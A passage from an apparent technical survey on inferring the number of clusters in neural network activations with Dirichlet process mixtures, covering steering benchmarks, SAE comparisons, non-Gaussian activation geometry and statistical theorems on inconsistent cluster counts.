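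These mixtures were also much smaller than the ones above. Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's own prompts, with 25 or 50 components for the places and 100 or 250 for the multiple-choice questions, and reported the best setting. The SAEs were pretrained on general text, which may explain part of their disadvantage.

Steering tests something else, namely whether a centroid can make the model write about the centroid's concept. Shafran and colleagues moved the activation vector part of the way towards a centroid:

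x′ = (1 − a)x + aμₖ,

with a between 0 and 1. The model then continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched a description of the component. For an SAE feature, they added a multiple of its direction instead.

On Gemma, the centroids had roughly twice the median score of SAE features. On Llama, they scored about a third higher, except at layer 8. The gain came from text that matched the concept better, though it was slightly less fluent on average. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better than either method.

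In a smaller trial at Gemma's layer 18, adding a multiple of the centroid scored 0.12 on average, compared with 0.24 for moving towards it. A centroid therefore seems to work as a location rather than as a direction.

Mixtures with more components did not steer consistently better. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the extra components mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones. The test cannot penalise this, because it compares each centroid only with its own description. Two components that split one concept, or even duplicated each other, could both score well.

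### Starting from a concept instead of a cluster

The tests so far check whether each cluster has a meaning. For the number of clusters to equal the number of concepts, each concept also needs a cluster. The k-means study of BERT by Hawasly and colleagues suggests that concepts often lack one. Even with 600 clusters, about a quarter of the 48 part-of-speech tags had no matching cluster. In a model trained on 1,272 finer grammatical categories, 77 per cent of the clusters matched a category, but only 26 per cent of the categories had a matching cluster.

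Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested something similar on current language models. The benchmark covers six concepts with many possible values each: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. They trained mixtures of 9,000 factor analyzers on general text and, for each concept, picked the component that responded most selectively to it. They then drew random points from that component, moved the model's activations towards them, and had a language model judge the resulting text. The overall score, from 0 to 2, combines whether the concept appears, how varied its examples are, how fluent the text is, and whether it still follows the user's instruction.

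| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, one component | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Selected SAE features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| One factor analyzer fitted to the concept | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Points scattered around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

The mixture beats the SAE on two models and loses on the other two. On Llama-3.1-8B, Shafran and colleagues found centroids better than SAE features at layer 22, whereas Appapogu and colleagues found the reverse at layer 19. They used different versions of the model and different scores, but the main reason for the disagreement may be that the first test starts from a centroid and checks whether it evokes its own concept, while the second starts from a concept and looks for a single component that covers it.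 A centroid can evoke its own narrow concept well even if no single component covers all vehicles.

Days of the week on Llama are the clearest failure. The selected component scored 0.32, but a factor analyzer fitted directly to activations for weekdays scored 1.80. So a Gaussian region that works for weekdays exists, but either none of the 9,000 components matched it or the wrong one was selected. The reason may be that the benchmark takes each vector from just before the target word, for example before "Egypt" in a sentence about the Great Pyramid. If clusters mostly follow the current word, that vector may belong to a cluster for "is" rather than one for countries. Inferring the number of components would not fix this mismatch.

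On Gemma-3-1B, points scattered in every direction around the concept's mean scored almost as well as the mixture. Appapogu and colleagues also found that methods using a subspace did consistently better when they centred it on the concept's mean activation rather than the origin. This counts in favour of clusters, which have a location, over SAE features, which have only a direction. But the scattered points did badly on the other three models, so a mean alone is often not enough.

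### Letting a distance threshold set the number

Some methods don't need the number of clusters set in advance. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) describes one that processes activation vectors one at a time, after centring them and scaling them to length 1. Each vector joins the region of the nearest exemplar if the distance between them is below a threshold, and otherwise becomes the exemplar of a new region. This is close to the rule in DP-means, except that exemplars never move. Rumbelow sets the threshold as a percentile p of the distances between pairs of vectors, so p = 1 means that 1 per cent of pairs are closer than the threshold.

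The table shows the number of regions at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows how well each concept's best region detects that concept in new text, averaged over 500 concepts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| p | Regions | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 |

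Each time p doubles, the number of regions falls to about a third of its previous value, and it doesn't level off over any range of p. Percentiles could hide such a range, because a wide gap between clusters contains few distances and so spans few percentiles. Still, the researcher's choice of p largely determines the number of regions.

The detection score hardly helps in choosing p, because it stays between 0.889 and 0.937 while the number of regions changes 83-fold. The best score, 0.937, was higher than the 0.911 scored by an SAE with 16,384 features, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features. But a classifier based only on which words a text contains scored 0.931, so the benchmark may mostly measure word recognition.

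For a given p, the number of regions also depends on the stopping rule. The method stops after one batch of 16,384 vectors adds no new region. If every vector still had a 1 in 16,384 chance of starting a region, 37 per cent of batches would add none. At that rate, another 100 million vectors would add about 6,100 regions. The rate would fall as more regions appeared, but one empty batch is weak evidence that the method has found every region.

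Using a threshold instead of a preset number of regions makes it possible to compare region counts across kinds of text and layers. With p = 8 and the same threshold for every kind of text, Rumbelow found 89 regions for chat at layer 20 of the base model, 54 for mathematics and 42 for code. The count for chat rose from 58 at layer 4 to 73 at layer 12 and 89 at layer 20, while the count for code barely changed. The chat runs at layer 20 processed three times as many vectors before stopping as those at layer 4, which may account for some of the rise.

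Two models can have nearly the same number of regions but divide the same prompts very differently. Rumbelow ran 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless prompts through instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama. At the layers that best separated the two kinds of prompt, Gemma had 162 regions and Llama had 161, but 37 of Gemma's regions contained only harmful prompts, compared with 91 of Llama's. Llama divided harmful requests more finely than Gemma did, and harmless requests less finely.

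Regions and SAE features can be similar in number without matching each other. At layer 12 of the base Gemma model, Rumbelow compared 20,295 regions with the 16,384 features of an SAE by checking whether they responded most strongly to the same tokens. Only 6.7 per cent of the features had a close match among the regions. Replacing an SAE's width with an inferred number of clusters would therefore change what is counted, as well as how the number is chosen.

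### Counting peaks in density

Another option is to count the places where vectors are most densely packed. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) does this without fixing the number of clusters or their shape in advance. On a question-answering task, the number of density peaks dropped sharply around the middle of the network, and the remaining peaks were less distinct. The early layers had peaks organised by meaning, especially when the prompt contained worked examples, and fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers. An inferred number of clusters can therefore reflect a real change in how a model processes its input, which a preset number could not.

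The drawback is that many vectors may not belong to any dense region. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, HDBSCAN's clusters were more clearly separated locally than the k-means clusters, but a count of them would cover less than a quarter of the sentence vectors.

### Clustering the features of an SAE

One can also cluster the SAE's features themselves. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* applies HDBSCAN to the directions of SAE features, measuring distance by the angle between them. One cluster from GPT-2 Small contains 17 features for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Another contains features for the days of the week, plus one for "yesterday". A third contains 11 features whose individual descriptions mention punctuation, numerical values and the like, but which as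 a group are clearly about cooking.

This kind of clustering can undo some feature splitting, but it doesn't determine how many concepts there are. The compass cluster could count as one concept, five directions or 17 features.

HDBSCAN left more than 90 per cent of features unclustered at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and about 65 per cent even at the best layer of GPT-2 Small. The Gemma dictionary has about 16,000 features, so nearly 15,000 were unclustered. A Dirichlet process mixture has to assign every feature to a cluster, so its count could range from a few hundred or fewer to nearly the dictionary width the researcher chose, depending on how broad its prior allows clusters to be.

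## Where activations depart from a mixture of Gaussians

A Dirichlet process mixture of Gaussians assumes that each activation vector belongs to one cluster, that each cluster is an elliptical cloud with few extreme values, and that the vectors are drawn independently. Simple versions also assume that every cluster has the same covariance. Measurements on real networks conflict with all of these assumptions. Some conflicts are easy to fix, for example by leaving out a few unusual tokens, but others change what the number of clusters means.

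### One cluster per vector

Superposition conflicts with the first assumption because it adds many features together in one vector. Suppose a layer represents 20 concepts that are independently on or off, and each adds its own direction to the vector when it is on. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and each puts the vector at a different point. If there is little noise around these points, a mixture needs a separate cluster for every combination that occurs in the data. The table shows the expected number of combinations that occur.

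| Vectors | Each concept on half the time | Each concept on 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,950 | 830 |
| 1 million | 645,000 | 8,300 |
| 100 million | 1,048,576 | 45,700 |

In the last column, the number of clusters grows tenfold between 10,000 and a million vectors, almost exactly as it would under a Pitman–Yor process with d = 0.5. The layer has 20 concepts, but someone who stopped at a million vectors might conclude that it has an unlimited number of rare ones.

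With more noise, the same 20 concepts can look like a single cloud. If the concepts have perpendicular directions and each is on half the time, the density has only one peak once the noise's standard deviation is at least half the length of each concept's shift. Depending on the noise, the number of visible groups can therefore range from one to a million.

Real concepts aren't independent, so many combinations never occur. But there is some evidence that activation vectors in language models are sums. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) used the average dot product to measure the similarity between vectors at different tokens of a text, then removed SAE features that had stayed active over a stretch of text. Across five models, removing one such feature lowered the similarity by 3 to 13 per cent, removing three lowered it by 4 to 24 per cent, and removing all active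 features lowered it by 44 to 68 per cent. If the tokens were similar because they belonged to the same cluster, we might expect a single feature to account for most of the similarity. However, an SAE describes everything as a sum, so it could split the centre of a real cluster into several features.

Clusters can also appear when activations are sums of feature directions. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. The compressed vector is by construction a sum of word directions. With 200 numbers in that vector, the directions formed clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers, but came back when training penalised large weights. There were 10,000 features in every case, so clusters of feature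 directions, like those that HDBSCAN finds in SAE dictionaries, may depend on which concepts occur together and how tightly the network compresses them.

### Curves and rings

Some concepts vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences in which only one thing changed, such as the day of the week, and examined the activation vectors at layer 19. The days lay in a circle. Ages and temperatures also formed smooth shapes, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Researchers call such shapes manifolds. Moving the activations gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers, so the positions in between also affect its output.

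Such shapes may come directly from the text. Prieto and colleagues found that the twelve months form a circle even in raw data showing which months each passage mentions, because neighbouring months tend to appear together.

A Gaussian mixture has no component shaped like a ring, so it has to cover a ring with several pieces. Take points spread evenly around a ring of radius 1, with a random error of 0.01 in their distance from the centre. The mixture can divide the ring into K equal arcs and put one elongated component on each. Halving the arcs doubles the density along the ring within each component but also halves the component's weight, so these two effects cancel. The gain comes from the curvature. An ellipse is straight, so it has to be thick enough to cover the bend in its arc. Its variance across the arc is about

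0.01² + π⁴/(45K⁴),

and the thickness, meaning the square root of this variance, falls as follows:

| Arcs | Thickness of each component |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 0.0115 |
| 32 | 0.0101 |
| 64 | 0.0100 |

Going from 32 arcs to 64 makes the components only 1 per cent thinner. This raises the total log density by about 96 for 10,000 vectors, which is too little to justify the extra components, but by about 9,600 for a million, which is more than enough. If the penalty for each extra parameter is about half the logarithm of the cluster's size, the best number of arcs is roughly 30 for 10,000 vectors, 70 for a million and 160 for 100 million.

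These figures are for the best single partition, and a fit with overlapping components would probably need fewer. But the number still grows with the amount of data even though there is only one ring, as we would expect from a theorem on misspecified components. Seven clusters would be sensible for days of the week, because they occupy only seven places on the ring, but colour and temperature have no such natural number.

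SAEs have a similar problem. Bhalla and colleagues found that an SAE often spreads a curve over many features, each of which responds to only part of it. In tests on artificial data with known manifolds, they could recover the manifolds by looking at which features tended to fire together and which tended to exclude each other.

Bhalla and colleagues also propose a model in which each vector is a sum of points from a few manifolds, so a ring would count once however many pieces it takes to cover it. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, instead use a model in which each vector lies on one of several curved surfaces. Their model drops the Gaussian shape but still assigns each vector to one group. A sum seems more realistic for language, since a sentence can mention both a colour and a day, but Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks follow their model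 exactly.

### Clusters with different spreads

To test whether classes really do share a covariance, Linderman and colleagues took the vectors for 1,000 ImageNet classes, reduced them to 128 dimensions and compared every pair of classes using the distance

D(C₁, C₂) = √(Σᵢ (ln λᵢ)²).

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of C₁⁻¹C₂, which give the ratio of the second class's variance to the first's in 128 directions. The distance is zero if the covariances are equal. If one class had twice the variance of the other in every direction, each logarithm would be 0.69 and the distance would be about 7.8.

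The estimated covariances of two classes would be some distance apart even if the true covariances were the same, because each estimate comes from a limited number of images. Linderman and colleagues therefore simulated covariances that differed only through sampling error, and found that the distances between the real classes were systematically larger. Much of the difference between classes was in overall size, since a class with more variance than average in one dimension tended to have more in nearly all of them. This helps explain why diagonal covariances with a common scale factor did well at recognising unfamiliar images.

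The simulation assumed Gaussian classes of average size. Heavy tails within the classes would also make their estimated covariances differ more, so part of the gap may come from tails rather than real differences in spread.

If clusters differ in spread, a model with a shared covariance will tend to split the broad ones. Suppose a Gaussian class has v times the shared variance in some direction. Cutting the class in half along that direction raises the log density by v/π per vector and lowers the log prior by ln 2 per vector. The best single partition therefore includes the cut if v is above π ln 2, or about 2.2, provided there are enough vectors to justify another component. A class that is this broad in many directions could split repeatedly. Giving each cluster its own covariance avoids this, but separate covariances need far more data to estimate.

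### Very large activations

In most language models, a few tokens have activation vectors with some very large entries, which researchers call massive activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models on about 19.5 million tokens. They looked for entries both larger than 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size of entries in the same vector. The table shows the largest entry they list for some of these models.

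| Model | Largest entry | Median size in the same vector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,630 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | 55 |

Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations, including Gemma-2-2B, even though the values they list for it give a ratio of only 59. In the vector from Gemma-3-27B, the largest entry adds as much to the squared length as 500 million entries of median size would.

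The large entries should have little direct effect on the number of clusters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) report in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that these entries occur in only a few tokens, at a few positions in the vector, and keep almost fixed ratios to each other. A mixture can put these tokens in one or two clusters of their own.

The indirect effects are probably larger. Suppose one token in a thousand has an entry of 17,664 in a position where other tokens have values around 3. The standard deviation for that position over the whole dataset is then about 560. A researcher who sets the typical cluster covariance from the whole dataset would assume clusters nearly 200 times too wide in that direction. PCA has a related problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* found that in models with massive activations in the middle layers, one or two directions contain 50 to 90 per cent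 of the variance in those layers, whereas other models need hundreds. A researcher who keeps enough directions to explain 90 per cent of the variance could be left with only the massive activations.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found no values above about 40 in Llama-3-8B, but Sun and colleagues found massive activations in that model. The two studies may have included different tokens. This suggests that leaving out the affected tokens before clustering would be a simple fix.

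Massive activations also complicate comparisons between layers. Sun and colleagues traced them to a block in the seventh of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers, and blocks near the end of the network cancel them. An extra cluster could therefore appear at layer 7 and disappear near the end without any change in the concepts the model represents.

Comparisons between models have the same difficulty, because massive activations depend on architecture and training. Chen and colleagues found peaks 14 to 23 times lower in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, than in ordinary models of similar size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers because its developers used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations without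 making a model worse at predicting text. Two models could therefore represent the same concepts but give different numbers of clusters.

### Heavy tails

In some layers, activations fall moderately far from the mean more often than they would under a Gaussian. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured activations along random directions in ESM3, a model trained on proteins. In layer 8, the largest of 100,000 values was 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, close to the 4.3 they expected for a Gaussian. In layer 29, the largest was 8.3 standard deviations from the mean, and the excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that is zero for a Gaussian, was 1.11.

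Heavy tails across a whole layer are compatible with a mixture of Gaussians, because clusters of different widths also produce them. Two equally common Gaussian clusters with the same mean and variances of 1 and 4 have an excess kurtosis of 1.08, about the same as layer 29. But the largest of 100,000 values from these two clusters would be only about 5 standard deviations from the mean. Explaining layer 29 therefore seems to require either a rare and very broad cluster or clusters that have heavy tails themselves.

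A Student t-distribution is the natural component for clusters with heavy tails. Its tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease, and with very many degrees of freedom it is practically Gaussian. *Learning from Students* (2024) fitted both distributions to the activations of three older language models. The t-distribution fitted better in all three, with between 4.5 and 6.8 degrees of freedom on average. However, pooling entries with different spreads would also produce heavy tails, even if each entry were Gaussian. Entries can differ in size, as *Less is MoE* (2026) found for the neurons of one mixture-of-experts model. The neurons' average activation size had a median of 0.17 and a 99th percentile of 1.17. Neither study measured tails within clusters, which would be the direct test.

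A t-distribution is equivalent to a blend of Gaussians with the same centre and different widths. A Gaussian mixture therefore tends to fit several concentric components to one heavy-tailed cluster, which inflates the count. The t-distribution that appears in Gibbs sampling doesn't prevent this, because its tails come only from uncertainty about the covariance. For a cluster of 10,000 vectors, it has at least 10,000 degrees of freedom and is practically Gaussian. To avoid the extra components, the model needs t-distributed components whose degrees of freedom stay low as the clusters grow.

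The best component also depends on where in the network the vectors come from. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama-3-8B, the values entering each block look roughly Gaussian, and the values inside the blocks look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails.

Image networks such as VGG set negative values to zero, so many of their neurons output exactly zero on most inputs. A Gaussian can't describe many identical zeros alongside a range of positive values. A more suitable component would give zero its own probability and model the positive values separately, for example with a gamma distribution. Even then, 20 such neurons could have over a million patterns of zero and non-zero outputs, so a better component shape would not solve the problem of combinations.

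### Length and direction

Many language models rescale the activation vector before each block uses it. Sun and colleagues give the formula for the usual method, leaving out a learned scale for each position:

RMSNorm(h) = √d h/‖h‖.

Every rescaled vector has length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 2,304 dimensions, the length is 48. The vectors therefore all lie on a sphere and differ only in direction. A Gaussian assigns probability to points inside and outside the sphere, where no rescaled vector can lie.

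The von Mises–Fisher distribution is designed for directions. For vectors of length 1, *Small-Variance Nonparametric Clustering on the Hypersphere* (2016) gives its density as proportional to

exp(τ μᵀx),

where μ is the cluster's average direction and a larger τ means a tighter cluster. For a fixed τ it has a conjugate prior, so Gibbs sampling works much as it does for Gaussians. *SiamMM* (2025) argues that this distribution suits image vectors better than a Gaussian once they have been scaled to the same length.

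The drawback is that a von Mises–Fisher cluster spreads equally in all directions along the sphere. It is a spherical Gaussian with variance 1/τ, restricted to the sphere. A cluster with a few main directions of spread would need several such components, so this choice could easily raise the count.

Tests of this distribution that don't fix the number of clusters in advance have been limited. *Streaming Inference for Infinite Non-Stationary Clustering* (2022) tried it on 3,600 artificial datasets of 1,000 observations each. The inferred number of clusters was often within the right order of magnitude, a modest result given that the model had generated the data.

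Using only directions makes most sense when a vector's length mainly reflects how strongly a concept is present. Vectors for the same concept then form a long streak pointing away from the origin, and rescaling them to equal length brings them together. Simon and colleagues found that lengths vary a lot in some vision models, moderately in language models such as GPT-2, and very little in ESM3.

Subtracting the average vector first is also important, because some layers have dimensions with large, nearly constant values on every input. A constant shift doesn't affect a Gaussian mixture if we shift the base distribution too, but it does affect a model of directions. In AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, Simon and colleagues found that the average vector was about 15 times as long as the typical deviation from it. Without the subtraction, two random activations would point only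 about 5 degrees apart, so nearly everything would look like one tight cluster.

### Neighbouring tokens

Tokens from the same text are not independent draws, and the dependence can be strong. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that, in two language models, a weighted sum of the vectors for the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80 per cent of the variance of a token's vector. Chance accounts for only part of this, since 500 random directions would explain about 22 per cent of the variance of a vector with 2,304 dimensions.

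Cagnetta and Acevedo found that similarity between tokens generally increased with depth in all five models they tested. Part of it came from content shared by the whole text, and the rest depended on the order of the tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the signal along a feature's direction often remains for some time after the feature fires, and that it fades faster if the tokens are shuffled.

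This reduces the information in a sample. Suppose each text contributes 1,000 tokens and two tokens from the same text have an average similarity of 0.1, where identical vectors have a similarity of 1. The average of a million token vectors is then only about as precise as the average of 10,000 independent ones. The mixture would still treat the tokens as a million independent observations. On the ring, it would use about 70 pieces, where 10,000 independent observations would justify about 30. It might also create a cluster for a single long article, just as some clusters of tissue images in the VGG study corresponded to individual patients.

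Lubana and colleagues found that activation vectors vary in more dimensions later in a text, which they interpret as a sign that later tokens carry more concepts. A sample of short texts could therefore give fewer clusters than a sample of long ones with the same number of tokens. SAEs, like Dirichlet process clustering, treat tokens as independent, so their features may have related problems.

One solution is to use only one token from each text, or a few that are far apart. A million vectors then require up to a million texts, but running a small model on that many is practical. Another is to subtract each text's average vector, which removes the content its tokens share. That content probably includes the topic, so this could remove the concepts a researcher wants to count. *Streaming Inference for Infinite Non-Stationary Clustering* instead modifies the Chinese restaurant process so that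 clusters can become more or less common over time.

### Where Gaussians do work

There are also reasons to think that Gaussians are a good approximation. *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) studies images generated by a GAN, a network that turns random noise into realistic pictures. When other networks turn these images into high-dimensional vectors, a linear classifier performs the same on those vectors as it would if we replaced each class with a Gaussian that had the same mean and covariance.

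This is useful for predicting how well a classifier will work, but it is little help in counting clusters. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) describes an earlier result in which a classifier trained on random labels reaches the same training loss on a Gaussian mixture as on a single Gaussian, so we can't use that loss to tell one cluster from many. The paper is about cases where the Gaussian approximation fails for data built from sums of underlying factors. Under superposition, activation vectors are also sums, so the approximation may fail for them too.

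Simon and colleagues also found that most layers look close to Gaussian along random directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian whatever the terms look like. For the 20 concepts that are each on half the time, values along a direction to which they all contribute equally have an excess kurtosis of −0.1 and would look almost Gaussian, even though the vectors form over a million clusters.

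The best evidence for Gaussians is that they fit activations well locally. Shafran and colleagues' factor analyzers reconstructed activation vectors fairly accurately, and the known classes in Linderman and colleagues' work were close enough to Gaussian to help identify unfamiliar images. But many different numbers of components can give a good local fit. On the ring, 64 short ellipses fit almost perfectly, and 128 would fit slightly better.

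## Why the reported number of clusters can mislead

A mixture model can produce too many clusters even if every cluster has the shape the model assumes. If the clusters have a different shape, the number can keep rising as data are added. In high dimensions, the model can also put all the items in one cluster or each item in a separate one. Statisticians have proved theorems about each of these problems under different conditions.

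### Extra clusters when the components are right

In *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) considered data with only one group, drawn from a standard normal distribution. They fitted a Dirichlet process mixture whose components had the correct shape, normal with variance 1, and used a standard normal as the base distribution for the means. They proved that the posterior probability of a single cluster goes to 0 as the amount of data grows, rather than to 1 as we would expect.

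Part of the reason lies in the prior. By the formula for partitions, moving one item out of a group of n multiplies the prior probability by only α/(n − 1). But any of the n items could leave, so the total odds of having one item alone, compared with having all of them together, are

n × α/(n − 1) ≈ α,

however large n is.

The data hardly change these odds. Splitting off an item x replaces its density under the existing cluster, which is close to N(0, 1), with its density under a new cluster, N(0, 2). The ratio of the two is

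e^(x²/4) / √2.

This is 0.71 for x = 0 and 6.7 for x = 3, and it averages exactly 1 over standard normal data. So splitting off an item carries no penalty on average, and the items most likely to be split off are those far from the mean.

The same is true of pairs, triples and so on. The prior odds of splitting off some group of k items are about α/k, and the average ratio for the data is again 1. Adding these up gives total odds of α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grow without limit as n increases. With α = 1, splitting off groups of up to 10 items contributes odds of about 2.9 in favour of two clusters over one, and groups of up to 1,000 items contribute about 7.5.

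Miller and Harrison (2013) proved a more general but weaker result in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components*. For Dirichlet process and Pitman–Yor mixtures with many kinds of components, including multivariate Gaussians, the posterior probability of the true number of components does not approach 1 as the amount of data grows. Even among partitions with the same number of groups, the prior strongly favours those with very small groups. If the Chinese restaurant process divides a million items into exactly two groups, the smaller one has at most 1,000 members about half the time. This preference for small groups seems to be a more important cause of the problem than the logarithmic growth in the number of groups under the prior.

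Miller and Harrison regard this as a misuse of Dirichlet process mixtures rather than a defect in them. The models estimate densities well, but they assume infinitely many components. The theorems are about data that have finitely many, so they would not apply if new concepts kept appearing without limit as more activations were collected from a layer.

### How large the extra clusters are

The extra clusters are small if the model assumes the right shape for the components. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, studied data from K components that differ only in location, with α fixed. The number of clusters still grows logarithmically with the number of data points n, but the total weight of the components beyond the K main ones shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

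For 100 million vectors, 1/√n is one in 10,000, so about 10,000 vectors would lie outside the main clusters. If the seating rule divides those 10,000 as usual, α = 1 gives about ten extra clusters. These would matter little to someone interested only in the main groups, but they would make rare concepts hard to count. A concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens has only 1,000 vectors in this sample and would be hard to tell from an extra cluster.

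Ascolani also studied caps on the number of components. Any cap of at least K is enough to estimate the density at the best possible rate, but reproducing the clusters of the exact posterior requires a number of components that grows as log n. A capped fit can therefore describe the data well and still give a different count from the exact posterior.

### Changing the prior

One response is to give α its own prior, as most researchers do. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that this can make the posterior concentrate on the true number of clusters where a fixed α does not. The posterior for α then shrinks towards 0 as the number of data points n grows, so each extra cluster multiplies the posterior probability by an additional factor of roughly 1/ln n.

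The main theorem has strict conditions. The data are one-dimensional, each component is zero outside an interval of fixed width, and the intervals of different components do not overlap. A uniform prior on α over any bounded range is suitable, but a gamma prior needs a high enough rate. In one example, the proof requires a rate of at least 38, which for an exponential prior means an average α of at most 0.026.

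Gaussian components always overlap, so the theorem does not cover them. Chaumeny and colleagues consider it unclear whether the result extends to multivariate Gaussians with unknown covariances. It may not, because in the standard normal example the odds in favour of an extra cluster grow roughly as ln n, which could cancel the factor of 1/ln n.

Another response is to drop the assumption of infinitely many components. A mixture of finite mixtures draws the number of components, K, from a prior, such as a geometric distribution, and then draws K weights from a Dirichlet distribution. The rest of the model is the same. Chaumeny and colleagues cite a 1994 proof by Nobile that the posterior for K converges to the true number if the components have the right shape and the mixture is identifiable, meaning that different mixtures never give the same density.

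This prior gives much less weight to very small clusters. If K = 2 and all proportions are equally likely, the probability that one group contains exactly one of n items is 2/(n + 1), or about two in a million for a million items. Under the Chinese restaurant process, the corresponding odds stay near α.

A mixture component can be empty, meaning that no data points are assigned to it, so the number of components, K, may be larger than the number of clusters. *CliPS* (2026) distinguishes the two by estimating a posterior for the number of filled components, and the most probable value can serve as the cluster count.

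### When the components have the wrong shape

Mixtures of finite mixtures give the right count only if the assumed cluster shape is exactly right. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* that if the shape is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to 0 as the data grow, so the count never settles on a value.

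The proof uses the fact that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on densities very close to the true one. The true density is not a finite mixture of the assumed components, and for any k, mixtures of at most k components cannot get arbitrarily close to it. The posterior probability of k or fewer components therefore approaches zero. The theorem requires that mixtures with enough components can approximate the true density as closely as we like, and that the component family is well behaved. Gaussians with unknown means and covariances meet the second condition.

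How much data this takes depends on how poorly the assumed cluster shape fits the data. Suppose the best mixture of k Gaussians in ten dimensions has an average log density per vector 0.001 below that of the true distribution. Another component adds 66 parameters, and a common approximation subtracts a penalty of half the logarithm of n for each. With 10,000 vectors, the total shortfall is 10 and the penalty is about 300, so k components are enough. With 10 million vectors, the shortfall is 10,000 and the penalty is only about 530, so an extra component can more than offset its penalty. The ring in the previous section likewise needed more arcs as the data grew.

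In two gene-expression datasets, Cai and colleagues found that the posterior for the number of clusters concentrated on a few values at any one sample size, but those values rose as the sample grew. A narrow posterior is therefore little evidence that the count is right.

Limiting the number of components doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically settles at the limit. Something similar may have happened in the test by Dinari and colleagues, where scikit-learn returned all 500 clusters it was allowed.

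Cai and colleagues conjecture that the count also diverges for Dirichlet process mixtures, but no general proof seems to have appeared. The closest result may be in *On Posterior Inference for the Number of Clusters* by Yang, Xia and colleagues (2019), who did not assume that the data come from a mixture. They proved that, for one-dimensional data and a uniform prior on the means over an interval of length L, s + 1 clusters are at least Cα/(sL) times as probable as s clusters in large samples, where C is a constant. This prevents the posterior from settling on a single number, but the bound alone would allow it to stay spread over a few numbers however large the sample. Chaumeny and colleagues cite this work as showing that the count diverges for uniform and Gaussian priors on the means. Even that result would not cover Gaussians with unknown covariances, which researchers use most often.

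There is a fairly short argument for the conjecture. For a fixed number of clusters t, the prior probability of a partition under the Chinese restaurant process is at most a power of n times its probability under a finite mixture with t components. When the data's clusters don't have the shape the model assumes, the likelihood penalty for using only t components grows exponentially with n, so it should eventually outweigh this factor.

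Standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, such as the BIC, are also affected. According to *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025), given enough data, several of these criteria choose a number of components whose best fit is as close to the true distribution as any candidate number can get. If the components have the wrong shape, that will usually be the largest candidate. The paper adds that there is no known general proof that such criteria choose the smallest adequate number when the model is wrong.

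### Too many dimensions for the data

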